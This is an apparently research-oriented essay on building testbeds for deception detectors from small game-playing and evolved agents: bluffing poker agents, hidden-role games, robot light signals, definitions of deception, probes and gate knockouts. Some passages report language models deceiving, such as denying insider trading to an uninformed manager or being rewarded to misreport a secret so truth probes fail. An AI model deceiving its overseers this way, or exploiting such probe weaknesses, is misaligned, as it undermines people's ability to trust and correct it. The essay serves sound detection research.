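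Agents can learn to bluff without being rewarded specifically for bluffing. *Learning to Bluff* (2007) reported this for the card game Lerpa. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, studied bluffing in a two-round poker game that they enlarged from six cards to 52. They trained two agents against each other for 100,000 games and then recorded another 100,000. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, in this case one with two hidden layers of 256 units. The other used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which works through the game and shifts towards actions that would have done better. The CFR agent's strategy is a table, so it has no activations for a detector to read.

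The researchers labelled bluffs by two rules. One counted every raise with an unpaired card below a ten. The other compared the agent's hand with those on which it usually made the same move, and also took payoffs into account. The opponent folded to 34% of the DQN's bluffs by the first rule and 39% by the second, compared with 36% and 37% for CFR. Which agent bluffed more successfully depends on the rule, although the differences are small. The first rule may also count some sensible bets as bluffs. Before the public card appears, a nine beats at least 28 of the other 51 cards, so a raise with a nine may be a bet on a decent hand.

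In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger bluffer, Solly, to play small versions of Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3. Players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and the others must bid higher or challenge. If everyone challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or raise it once (a rebid). The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one.

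Solly observes its own digits, its position, and every bid and challenge so far. It learned by playing billions of hands against copies of itself, using a method that moves play towards a strategy opponents cannot exploit. It makes misleading bids because predictable ones would reveal its hand. A player holding three 2s who bids "four 2s" needs one more among the other six digits and will be right 91% of the time. With a single 2, the player needs three more and will be right only 32% of the time. If Solly made this bid only with strong hands, opponents could infer its hand from the bid, so it sometimes makes the same bid with weak hands.

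Solly played about as well as former Wall Street traders with decades of experience. It won 54% of 100 three-player hands, and its winnings were not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.27). It rebid in roughly 33% of hands, while each human did so in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as more bluffing, but players also rebid with strong hands, so identifying bluffs would also require checking the players' digits. Even then, a false bid may be an honest overestimate, because no player knows the total.

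Solly's memory is limited to the current hand, so it can't adapt to an opponent who has called its last three bluffs. Dewey and colleagues also trained separate agents solely to beat frozen copies of Solly. These agents won about 1.0 units per round from an early version and about 0.25 from the fully trained one, so some of its play was still exploitable.

### Hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, players mislead others about whose side they are on. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces one called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of a map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier only wants to harvest trees. Each player sees just the nearby part of the map and can only move or shoot, so blue players have to infer the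 others' roles from their actions. Red earns 10 points for killing the general, loses 10 if blue rescues him and gets 5 if time runs out.

In half of the runs, red also earned a bonus for making its own role harder to guess. To calculate it, red estimates how likely each role would be to take the same action, given what the observer thinks red has seen. If *π*(*a* | *z*) is the probability that role *z* takes action *a*, and *P*(*z*) is the observer's current belief that red has that role, then

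*ρ* = *π*(*a* | red) / Σ *π*(*a* | *z*) *P*(*z*)

is the factor by which a Bayesian observer would multiply its belief that the player is red. The bonus is −log *ρ*. Say an observer gives red a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. If a red player would take some action half the time and the others a tenth of the time, *ρ* is about 2.8. The observer's suspicion rises to 56%, and red loses about 1.0. If blue players would take an action half the time and the others a tenth, suspicion falls to 6% and red gains about 1.2. The bonus is small when the observer already knows the role, so red has little reason to keep up a failed disguise.

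Blue players gave others' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that counting the players in each role would give 0.659, and conclude that blue would have done better to ignore what it saw. But there were only four runs per condition, and the 95% intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap. Blue's stated beliefs also came from a separate network that did not control its actions, so they do not prove that blue acted on a false belief. Red's score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus, which is some evidence that blue did, though red still usually lost.

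Red did not learn to deceive without the bonus, but green did, although it never received one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to pass for green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to hide its role to survive. If so, green's disguise might not have harmed blue, and might even have stopped it from shooting a harmless player. The disguise would then not meet the functional definition of a deceptive signal.

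### Emergent and rewarded deception

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception that emerges during training from deception that designers program into the reward. Solly's bluffs and green's disguise emerged from the rules of the game, while red's disguise appeared only when the reward included a bonus for it.

Emergent deception is the better test of a detector because the experimenter did not tell the agent how to deceive. It also resembles the case that worries developers, in which a system starts to deceive because doing so helps with something else. But it may never appear, as the silent Beneficiaries and the unrewarded red players show, so the experimenter has to search the recorded games for examples.

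Rewarding deception produces examples more reliably and allows a clean comparison, since the same agent can be trained with the deception bonus set to zero. But the network can also learn to represent the reward itself. In Aitchison and colleagues' work, the network that chooses actions also predicts how much bonus the agent will earn. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that prediction, then fail on an agent like Solly that makes no such prediction. To check for this, experimenters could train a probe on agents that received the bonus and test it on agents whose deception emerged without one.

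Rewarding a model for false answers can also cause a detector to mistake lies for the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a language model rewarded for misreporting a secret bit. Probes trained to recognise the truth on honest cases alone scored close to 0 on deceptive ones, while those trained on both reached an AUROC of 1.000. With only two possible answers, a lie is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that follows the answer the model is supposed to give is wrong whenever the model lies. Small games with three or more possible signals would make this mistake easier to spot.

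Both kinds of deception are safe to study. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) puts Solly and the hidden-role agents in the lowest of its four risk classes because they could not deceive anyone outside their games. For the same reason, a detector's success on these agents is weak evidence that it would detect deception elsewhere.

### Looking inside small players

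Recent work has begun to examine what card-playing networks represent, but not yet how they bluff. *IRumAI* (2026) trained a rummy agent by reinforcement learning and fitted a linear probe to 256 of its activations to predict the opponent's hidden cards. The data came from 6,000 games against three scripted opponents, with all positions from a game placed together in either the training or the test data. The probe's AUROC was 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a baseline that only rules out cards visible elsewhere, and its 13 most likely cards included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand. The network had evidently learned something about the hand from the cards the opponent took and discarded.

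The card-counting baseline would be just as useful for testing probes for bluffing. Such a probe could succeed just by detecting a weak hand and a high bid, both of which are among the agent's inputs. Beating a classifier that saw those inputs directly would be stronger evidence that the probe detects something more.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probed a transformer trained on poker for the rank of a hand and its chance of winning. A probe with a hidden layer was more accurate than a linear one. The network may encode this information nonlinearly, but a more powerful probe can also compute something that the network never did.

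### Evolution and reinforcement learning compared

| | Evolved robots | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 30 or 33 weights | Sidney game: 30 table entries per pair; Solly: about 110,000 weights before the output layers; hidden-role agents: about two million in the memory layer alone |
| **Independent runs** | 20 lineages per breeding scheme | Sidney game: 1,000 pairs per setting; hidden-role game: four per group |
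| **Full analysis** | Feasible weight by weight | Easy for the tables, but they have no activations; very hard for the large networks |
| **Misleading behaviour** | Lighting up away from food | Bids that hide a weak hand; actions that suit another role |

Reinforcement learning has produced the more sophisticated deception. Solly varies its bids with its hand and everything said so far, and red's bonus depends on an estimate of what others believe. But each trained network may only be applying responses that worked during training. Smith and colleagues would call that conditioned deception, rather than tactical deception, which aims at another agent's beliefs.

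Much of the difference in size comes from the tasks and researchers' habits. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi favour reinforcement learning partly because many evolutionary models only let agents choose from a fixed list of strategies. That objection doesn't apply to the robots, because their weights could take many values and nobody wrote their signalling strategies in advance. Reinforcement learning doesn't require 256 units in each layer. Kuhn poker, for example, has so few information states that a network with a few hidden units could play it.

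Memory makes full analysis much harder with either method. If the earlier ten-sensor network, with its 1,024 possible situations, remembered its last five steps, it could receive about 10¹⁵ (1,024⁵) different sequences. Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice avoid this problem because the rules limit the length of a hand, and a network can receive the whole history as input, as Solly does.

Small agents also take less compute to train repeatedly. Each hidden-role run took 300 million interactions, which helps explain why there were only eight runs. An experimenter could train a small Kuhn poker player hundreds of times from different random starts and compare each copy's bluffing rate with the one-third that theory predicts. The experimenter could also evolve the same network to play the same game. If a detector worked on the bluffers from one method but failed on those from the other, it would probably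 be responding to a by-product of the training.

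## Deciding when a signal counts as deceptive

The Lausanne researchers used two different words for much the same behaviour. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called the robots' habit of lighting up away from food "deceptive". Two years later, Mitri and colleagues wrote that selection had led robots bred under the same scheme to "conceal" information. Anyone building a test for detectors has to decide whether such behaviour counts as deceptive, because a detector's score depends on which signals are labelled that way. Researchers often avoid this decision. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

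Each of the available definitions of deception requires its own measurements. A functional definition depends on who gains and who loses from a signal, an informational one on whether the signal moves probabilities away from the truth, and an intentional one on why the sender sent it.

### Who gains and who loses

The functional definition comes from research on animals such as butterflies and fireflies, which can mislead predators or prey without plausibly intending anything. The survey *AI Deception* adopts it for AI systems. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive if it leads a receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the signaller. The definition leaves open whether either party has anything like a mind.

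To apply this definition, an experimenter has to measure how the signal changed both parties' payoffs, which is fairly easy in a simulator. The experimenter saves the state of the world just before a robot lights up and runs it forward twice, once with the light on and once with it forced off. The difference in a robot's points between the two runs is the signal's effect on that robot. Small changes can send robots down quite different paths, so the experimenter has to repeat the comparison many times with different random numbers.

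To exclude accidents, the definition requires that the sender benefit. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that if a sender benefits from misleading others, selection or learning will reinforce the signal, which explains why it keeps appearing. But whether the sender benefits depends on which alternative its payoff is compared with. In one game they construct, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, more than the 0 it would have earned by revealing the truth but less than the 12 it would have earned with an uninformative signal. For a robot, the experimenter should therefore compare the payoff from lighting up with the payoffs from both staying dark and signalling honestly.

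Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether a signal must harm the receiver to count as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis would drop this condition because people tell white lies for the listener's own good, and because the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the sender signals. Those are good reasons for a general theory of deception. But in a test of safety tools, harm to the receiver is much of what people care about, so it is worth measuring even if the definition leaves it out.

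### Whether the signal leads away from the truth

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception in a way meant to apply even to bacteria. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. These probabilities follow from the sender's habits, so nobody needs to hold them as beliefs. Skyrms calls it deception when a sender systematically sends misinformation and benefits from it at the receiver's expense.

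One of Skyrms's own examples shows a weakness in his definition of deception. The world is in one of three equally likely states, and the sender uses one signal for states 1 and 2 and another for state 3. When the receiver sees the shared signal, it picks a compromise action that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and the receiver 8. If it had known the exact state, it would have picked an action that gave the sender 2 and itself 10. The shared signal raises the probability of a false state from 1/3 to 1/2, so Skyrms counts it as deceptive.

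Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the sender has only said something true and vague: "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth." Fallis and Lewis make the same point with a ball hidden under one of three cups. When a player lifts an empty cup, the probability they give the wrong remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but they have clearly learned something.

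A better measure looks at the whole set of probabilities. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring how far a signal leaves the receiver from the truth as

*d* = −log₂ *P*(true state | signal)

which is 0 when the signal makes the truth certain and grows as the truth becomes less probable. In Skyrms's example, the shared signal reduces *d* from 1.58 bits to 1, so it brings the receiver closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis then alter the sender so that it really does mislead. It now sends signal 1 in seven out of nine cases of state 1 and two out of nine cases of state 2, and signal 2 in the remaining cases. When it sends signal 1 in state 2, the probability of the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and *d* rises to 2.17 bits. The receiver still does best to choose the compromise action, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Misleading signals can therefore persist even when the receiver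 responds as well as it can.

An experimenter can calculate *d* by counting how often each state of the world accompanies each signal. The result can be counterintuitive, as it is for fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. When the trick was new, the signal made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once the trick is established, the signal raises the probability of both equally and indicates only that one of them is there. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then no longer deceptive, although they admit that it still seems to be.

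Godfrey-Smith would still call the predator's signal deceptive. He distinguishes uses of a signal that help sustain it from uses that would destroy it if they became common. Males keep responding because the signal often leads to a mate, and they would stop if it nearly always led to a predator. Fallis and Lewis reply that deception doesn't always work this way. In their altered game, the receiver would respond to signal 1 the same way even if the sender used it every time state 2 occurred. But an experimenter can still test for destructive uses by making the suspect signal more frequent and letting the receivers evolve further.

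### What the sender would have done otherwise

Any definition of deception based only on outputs will count some accidents as deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not tell the user. Someone reading the transcripts would call these cases deceitful, though nothing in the machine depends on what the user believes.

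In ordinary usage, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this idea into a set of tests on behaviour, restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). The tests use a causal diagram of a situation's chance events, decisions and payoffs to work out what each player would do if part of the diagram were different.

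- A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.
- A player intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some alternative policy, provided the outcome were guaranteed anyway.
- A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the statement, and the sender does not believe it.

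Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent benefits from attacking only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent does best by attacking only if the signaller retreats.

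Suppose a weak signaller defends and the opponent holds back. The opponent would also have held back had it seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak, so by the test above it falsely believes the signaller is strong. If the opponent were never going to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points instead of 2, so it defended in order to prevent the attack. The signaller also doesn't believe itself strong, but this condition rules out little here, because a signaller that defends whether it is strong or weak isn't acting on any belief about its strength.

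Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions in every possible setting of a game. They warn that this may take too long in larger games, but it is easy with very small agents. Their second game would also suit a test of detectors. A sender sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports it to a receiver, who bets on it. The sender usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the receiver bets on the next number up. The receiver's best strategy is to trust every report, so the same sender produces both honest and deceptive signals.

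These tests are hard to apply to agents with fixed weights, because they depend on what a player would choose if its choices had different effects, and an evolved robot never chooses its policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A Lausanne robot does not fit this definition, since its weights stay the same all its life, but its lineage might. An experimenter could find out by evolving the robots again among receivers that cannot see the light. If the lineage stopped lighting up away from food, its earlier signals must have depended on their effect on receivers.

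It would be odd to say that the lineage intended anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intentionally caused only if the agent's decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Nobody has shown that a lineage, or a robot with 30 weights, has such a model. For a lineage, the intention test mostly reduces to whether selection favoured the signal because it misled others, which the functional definition already covers.

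### Passive, conditioned and tactical deception

Besides separating deceptive signals from honest ones, researchers sort deceptive behaviour by how much the sender takes the receiver into account. Smith and colleagues use three levels, adapted from a 1986 framework by Mitchell and Thompson. Passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, is always on. Conditioned deception is a fixed response to a cue, as when an opossum plays dead under threat. In tactical deception, the sender acts because of the effect it expects to have on another's mind. A poker player bluffs because they expect the opponent to fold, and would play differently against someone who never folds.

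*Detecting Animal Deception* (Courtland, 2015) describes Robert Mitchell's four levels of deception. At level one, the receiver's behaviour has no effect on the sender during its lifetime, though it affects which senders leave offspring. At level two, the sender responds to another animal in a preset way, like an angler fish that moves its lure only when prey is near. At level three, the sender learns from results, like a dog that limps because limping has earned it attention. At level four, the sender plans to give the receiver a false belief.

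Smith and colleagues merge levels two and three, because the distinction between innate and learned behaviour means little for a language model. The distinction seems worth keeping for small agents, because the experimenter knows whether evolution fixed a response or the agent learned it from its own rewards.

An experimenter can separate conditioned from tactical deception by changing what the receiver believes or does and seeing whether the sender adapts. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors.

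Shkolnikov applied a test of this kind to two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading agent that had used a secret tip and now had to tell its manager whether it had received inside information. With the payoff held neutral, Gemma preferred denial more strongly, by 33 percentage points, when the manager did not already know than when the manager did. For Qwen, the difference was 13 points. Both differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively.

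A sender that adapts may still be following a learned cue. Courtland gives the example of a primate that mates only when its rival can't see it. The primate may understand what the rival knows, or it may have learned that mating in view of the rival leads to a beating. A test is more convincing if the receiver's knowledge changes in a way that the sender can observe but has never had a chance to learn from. Even then, the result wouldn't be proof, because a network can generalise from familiar cues to similar ones.

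A sender can also fail the test just because it lacks the right sensors. The Lausanne robots sensed red light, blue light, food and poison, so they could not detect whether another robot trusted blue light. A robot's own light changed with its surroundings, so its behaviour was conditioned in the sense of Smith and colleagues. On Mitchell's scale, that behaviour could be level one or two. Four of the weights connected the camera's blue-light inputs to the robot's own lamp, so a robot could evolve to respond to other robots' lights, and an experimenter could tell from those weights whether it did. A robot could not learn from the receivers' reactions, because its network did not change during its life.

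### The same lights in two crowds

Even a sender with a fixed rule can be misleading at one moment and helpful at the next. For example, ten robots might each light up with probability 0.1 at the food and 0.6 elsewhere. From a distance, the food and the poison look like identical red glows, and every robot is at one or the other. A newcomer notices one lit robot and has to choose a glow. Without the robot's light, it would find the food half the time.

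If *n* robots are at the food, the share of lights that mark food is

0.1*n* / [0.1*n* + 0.6(10 − *n*)]

With five robots at the food, there are on average 0.5 lights there and 3 at the poison, so 14% of the lights mark food. With eight, the share is 40%. With nine, there are on average 0.9 lights at the food and 0.6 at the poison, and the share is 60%. A newcomer that heads for the light therefore does much worse than chance when five robots are at the food and somewhat better than chance when nine are, although every robot follows the same rule in both cases.

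The result also depends on how the newcomer responds to light. The table gives its chance of finding the food.

| What the newcomer does | Five robots at the food | Nine robots at the food |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes to the light** | 14% | 60% |
| **Goes to the other glow** | 86% | 40% |
| **Ignores the light** | 50% | 50% |

These verdicts use a baseline of 50%, which holds only because there are two glows and nothing else to tell them apart. Other baselines change the verdicts. Measured against the share of robots at the food, lights are too rare there in both crowds (14% of lights against 50% of robots in one, 60% against 90% in the other). If the baseline is floor space, lights are too common at the food in both crowds, since the food disc covered only 2.4% of the Lausanne arena. Calling a signal "misleading" therefore means little unless the experimenter says what the receiver would have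 done without it.

Crowding also mattered in the real experiment. When Mitri and colleagues lowered the mutation rate, there were fewer lights at the food, but a denser crowd there made up for this.

A detector that reads only a robot's activations may be unable to tell whether the robot's signal is deceptive, because that also depends on how the receiver responds. Suppose a lit robot's sensor readings are the same whether a newcomer approaches lights or avoids them. The lit robot's activations are then the same too, because its network has no memory. But with five robots at the food, the light harms a newcomer that approaches and helps one that stays away, so the signal is deceptive only in the first case.

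A detector that reads only the sender cannot tell these cases apart. If a test set contains every sender state twice, once with each kind of newcomer, the detector gives both copies the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. This matters in practice because about a third of the final Lausanne robots were repelled by blue light. If receivers avoid the light at that rate, a detector that flags every such signal will be wrong about a third of the time.

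An experimenter can avoid the problem by using the same receiver throughout, by giving the detector the receiver's activations as well, or by labelling each signal according to its effect on a typical receiver. The problem is also smaller if the sender can remember how the receiver behaved earlier, because the sender's activations may then reflect how the receiver will respond.

Using Skyrms's probabilities gives yet another result. A newcomer that knows the robots' rule, and knows that five of them are at the food, can infer from a light at the poison that the food is probably at the other glow. The probability of the true state rises from 50% to 86%, and *d* falls from 1 bit to 0.22. The light is therefore helpful by the informational definition, even though a newcomer that simply approached it would drive onto the poison. The rare light at the food counts as misleading because it raises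 *d* to 2.81 bits, even though a newcomer that approached it would be fed.

### The Lausanne robots under each definition

The two experiments used almost the same robots, so the definitions differ mainly over which part of the robots' behaviour matters and how good the evidence is.

| Definition | 2007 robots | 2009 robots |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional** | Probably deceptive, though nobody measured the sender's gain from each light | Concealment at the food; lights elsewhere unresolved |
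| **Informational** | Unclear, because the paper gives no probabilities | Mostly concealment; light still carried some information |
| **Destructive uses of a signal** | Lights away from the food are deceptive | Lights away from the food are deceptive |
| **Intentional** | Not shown for the robot or the lineage | Not shown for the robot or the lineage |

The functional case for calling the 2007 robots deceptive is that most lineages approached light even though it was more common away from food, and colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them. Floreano and colleagues suggest that lighting up elsewhere evolved to reduce competition at the food. But a robot that lights up elsewhere is not eating, so it can gain only later, by reaching the food when fewer others are there, and every other robot shares that benefit. Going dark at the food brings an immediate benefit, mainly to the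 robot itself, so selection for it should be much stronger.

The 2009 data support this reading. Mitri and colleagues found that as the robots evolved, they lit up less both at the food and elsewhere, with the larger drop at the food. If selection had mainly favoured luring others away, we would expect the robots to light up more often elsewhere.

Some philosophers would call hiding the food's location in this way "keeping someone in the dark" rather than deceiving them. Others, as Fallis and Lewis note, think that preventing someone from learning the truth is enough for deception. Most philosophers prefer the narrower usage, which makes "concealment" the better word for the silence at the food in 2009. That usage doesn't settle what to call the lights elsewhere, some of which may well have drawn robots away from food.

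The information index is not enough to decide this either, because it measures how strongly light and food are associated but not in which direction. It is 0.12 whether food lies in the bluest quarter of a robot's view 52% of the time or in the dimmest quarter 52% of the time, although following the light would be a mistake in the second case. To label signals, an experimenter needs to know how often food lies in each of the four quarters.

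Godfrey-Smith's criterion is the clearest for classifying the lights away from food. Lights at the food maintain the attraction to blue, which lights elsewhere weaken. Floreano and colleagues report that the attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, as expected if misleading lights were destroying the response they relied on.

### Recording several labels for each signal

The same light can count as deceptive under one reasonable definition and not under another, so a test set should record the measurements behind each verdict. An experimenter could do this in five steps.

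1. **Log the moment of signalling.** Save the state of the world, all sensor readings and activations, the random numbers, and the value of the light output before the network turns it into on or off. If the agent picks its signals at random, save their probabilities too. Shkolnikov found that language models sometimes gave a false answer only because random sampling picked one they had rated lower than the truth.
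2. **Calculate the information.** Count how often the signal accompanies each state of the world in that crowd, choose a baseline and record the change in *d*.
3. **Test the receiver.** Place each receiver near a stationary, lit robot 100 times, as Mitri and colleagues did, and record whether it follows the light, avoids it or ignores it.
4. **Replay the moment without the signal.** Record how the sender's and the receiver's payoffs change. For a robot that stayed dark at the food, replay it with the light forced on, to measure what it gained by concealment.
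5. **Change the receiver.** Make it ignore the light or show it where the food is, and record whether the sender's signals change, first within its lifetime and then after further evolution.

Take the crowd with five robots at the food, and a newcomer that sees a lit robot at the poison. The record for that one light would look like this:

| Measurement | Newcomer that approaches light | Newcomer that avoids light |
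|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Helpful: *d* falls from 1 bit to 0.22 | Helpful: *d* falls from 1 bit to 0.22 |
| **Response** | Goes to the poison | Goes to the food |
| **Receiver's payoff** | Lower than without the light | Higher than without the light |
| **Sender's payoff** | Unknown until replayed | Unknown until replayed |
| **Sender adapts in its lifetime** | No | No |

The experimenter can then define "deceptive" as a combination of these entries, such as a loss for the receiver and a gain for the sender, and should do so before running any detector. Otherwise, the experimenter could too easily pick the definition that gives the best score. Signals that count as deceptive under some definitions but not others can form a separate group, so that a detector's mistakes on them don't count as mistakes on the clear cases.

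## Explaining completely how a small agent produces its signals

To check whether a detector responds to the right part of a sender's network, an experimenter needs to know how the network produced the signal. A label shows only that the signal misled a receiver. The difficulty of working out how the network produced it depends more on whether the network has hidden units and memory than on how many weights it has. The Lausanne robots are the easiest case because they had no hidden units and almost no memory.

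### Ten weights and a threshold

A Lausanne robot's lamp depends on only ten of its 30 weights, since the other 20 drive the tracks. In the network that Floreano and colleagues describe, the weighted sum of the sensor readings goes through tanh, a curve that turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and the lamp is on if the outcome is above 0. Because tanh never changes a number's sign, the lamp is on exactly when

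*aF* + *bP* + Σ(*rᵢRᵢ* + *sᵢBᵢ*) > 0

Here *F* and *P* are the readings for recent contact with food and poison, and *Rᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the amounts of red and blue in quarter *i* of the camera image. The lower-case letters are the weights, each between −1 and 1. The equation applies to every situation the robot could meet.

Suppose a robot has a food weight *a* of −0.8, has not touched poison, and gets a steady +0.3 from its camera inputs. While it stands on the food, *F* is 1 and the sum is −0.5, so the lamp is off. After the robot leaves, *F* shrinks by a factor of 0.95 every 50 milliseconds, and after *n* steps the sum is

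0.3 − 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ

This is −0.002 after 19 steps and +0.013 after 20, so the lamp comes on one second after the robot leaves the food. One negative weight and a fading sensor reading produce the whole pattern, though to an observer the robot might seem to keep quiet about the food and then advertise a place that has none.

The steady +0.3 is a simplification, because camera readings change as a robot moves, and feeding robots partly block the red glow of the food. If the robot has the version of the controller with the extra constant input that Mitri describes, part of the +0.3 could come from that input, regardless of what the robot sees.

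The formula has no term for a receiver, because the blue inputs register only light and not how other robots respond to it. The weights also don't record why they evolved. Selection could have favoured a food weight of −0.8 because lights at the food attracted competitors, or a chance mutation could have produced it in the last generation. Only saved ancestors and control lineages can help distinguish these histories.

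The formula shows which signalling rules are impossible. For example, if food contact and blue light are each either present or absent, and the other readings are fixed, no choice of weights makes a robot light up when exactly one of the two is present and stay dark otherwise. This rule is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which a single weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute.

However, the formula only gives the lamp's state for a given set of readings. The readings depend on the 20 track weights, the arena and the other nine robots. An experimenter still has to run the simulator to find out whether a robot tends to light up away from food.

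### Networks of logic gates

Markov Brains are small networks that can compute XOR and have memory. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes how they work. In the simplest version, every unit is either on or off, and logic gates connect the units. A gate reads some of the units, looks up its output in a small table and writes it to one or more units for the next step. A gate with two inputs and one output can have any of 16 tables, including AND and XOR. If several gates write to the same unit, it turns on if any of them writes a 1. Evolution can change the number of gates, their tables and their connections.

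A Markov Brain can be analyzed completely even though it has memory, because everything it retains from its past is in the current pattern of its units. A network with 16 units has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, so a table with one row per pattern gives its next step after any history. The table takes up only about 130 kilobytes.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, used such tables to work out which units influence which others and so test a statistical measure of information flow. The tables helped them rule out connections that make no difference, such as an input to a gate whose output is always 0. They still call the resulting map approximate. One difficulty is that a table covers every possible pattern, while a working network produces only a few of them. Their recordings of each network contained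 64 snapshots for one task and 20 for the other, so a connection could matter in the table but have no effect in the recorded activity.

#### Removing gates

A knockout shows which gates a behaviour depends on. In *Evolution leads to a diversity of motion-detection neuronal circuits*, Tehrani-Saleh, LaBar and Adami (2018) evolved 100 populations of Markov Brains to detect motion with two sensors. Each sensor registered whether an object was present at two successive moments, giving 16 possible patterns. The network had to classify three of them as motion in one direction, three as motion in the other and ten as stationary. In 75 populations, the best network classified all 16 correctly.

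The researchers then removed each gate in turn and retested the network. They called a gate essential if the score fell and redundant if it did not. The 75 networks had between two and ten essential gates, averaging 4.82, and a larger number of redundant ones. Although all the networks behaved identically on the task, no one could have learned how one worked by understanding another.

Some of the extra gates probably protect against mutations. When the researchers wrote a simple, perfect motion detector by hand and evolved it further, its descendants became more complex even though their scores could not improve. On the whole, the descendants were less sensitive to losing a gate, although some were more sensitive. These experiments had no penalty for extra gates and used very high mutation rates, so experimenters who want senders that are easier to understand could try penalising each gate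 or lowering the mutation rate.

Removing one gate at a time can be misleading. If two identical gates write to the same unit, removing either changes nothing, so both look redundant even if the network fails without the pair. Copies seem to have been common. When Tehrani-Saleh and Adami repeated the motion task and left duplicates out of the count, the networks averaged 7.92 gates, of which 5.23 were essential. A better test, feasible in small networks, is to remove every possible combination of gates. The largest of these motion detectors had 17 gates and so 131,072 combinations, and testing each on all 16 patterns would take about two million very short runs.

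Silencing a unit is less straightforward than removing a gate, because other gates still read from the unit, so it must have some value. Hintze and colleagues point out that an experimenter could set it to 0, to 1 or to a random value, and that the damage depends on the choice. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an example in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they had on other questions changed almost nothing. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so setting them to zero had removed a constant that the answer depended on. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carried information about the particular question.

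When experimenters knock out a gate in a signalling agent, they would do better to record whether the signal changes, separately for the situations labelled deceptive and honest. The motion studies used the overall score, which can fall when a gate essential for steering is removed, even if that gate has nothing to do with the lamp.

#### Exact formulas that are hard to understand

Even an exact description of a network can be hard to understand. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, evolved agents to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks drifted sideways as they fell, and the sensors had a gap between them, so the agents had to compare what they sensed at different moments. In 18 of 200 lineages, Markov Brains got all 80 starting conditions right. The researchers converted one of these 16-unit networks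 into eight logical formulas that reproduce it exactly. One of them is easy to read:

*unit 6 turns on if unit 4 is off and either sensor 0 or unit 6 is on*

Unit 6 is a simple memory. Sensor 0 can switch it on, and it stays on until unit 4 resets it. But the formula for unit 10 lists five alternative conditions involving seven units, and has no obvious meaning. Marstaller and colleagues call such designs "epistemically opaque". They add that, in general, there may be no practical way to find the shortest set of formulas for a network.

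They also measured what the internal units "knew" about the world, using

*R* = *I*(*E*; *M* | *S*)

This is the information, in bits, that the internal units *M* hold about a feature *E* of the world beyond what the sensors *S* show at that moment. The features included the block's size, its direction and which side of the agent it was on. Some units mostly tracked one feature, but most features were spread over several units. A pair of units can also hold more information together than the two hold separately in total. A probe that examines units one by one could therefore miss something the network represents.

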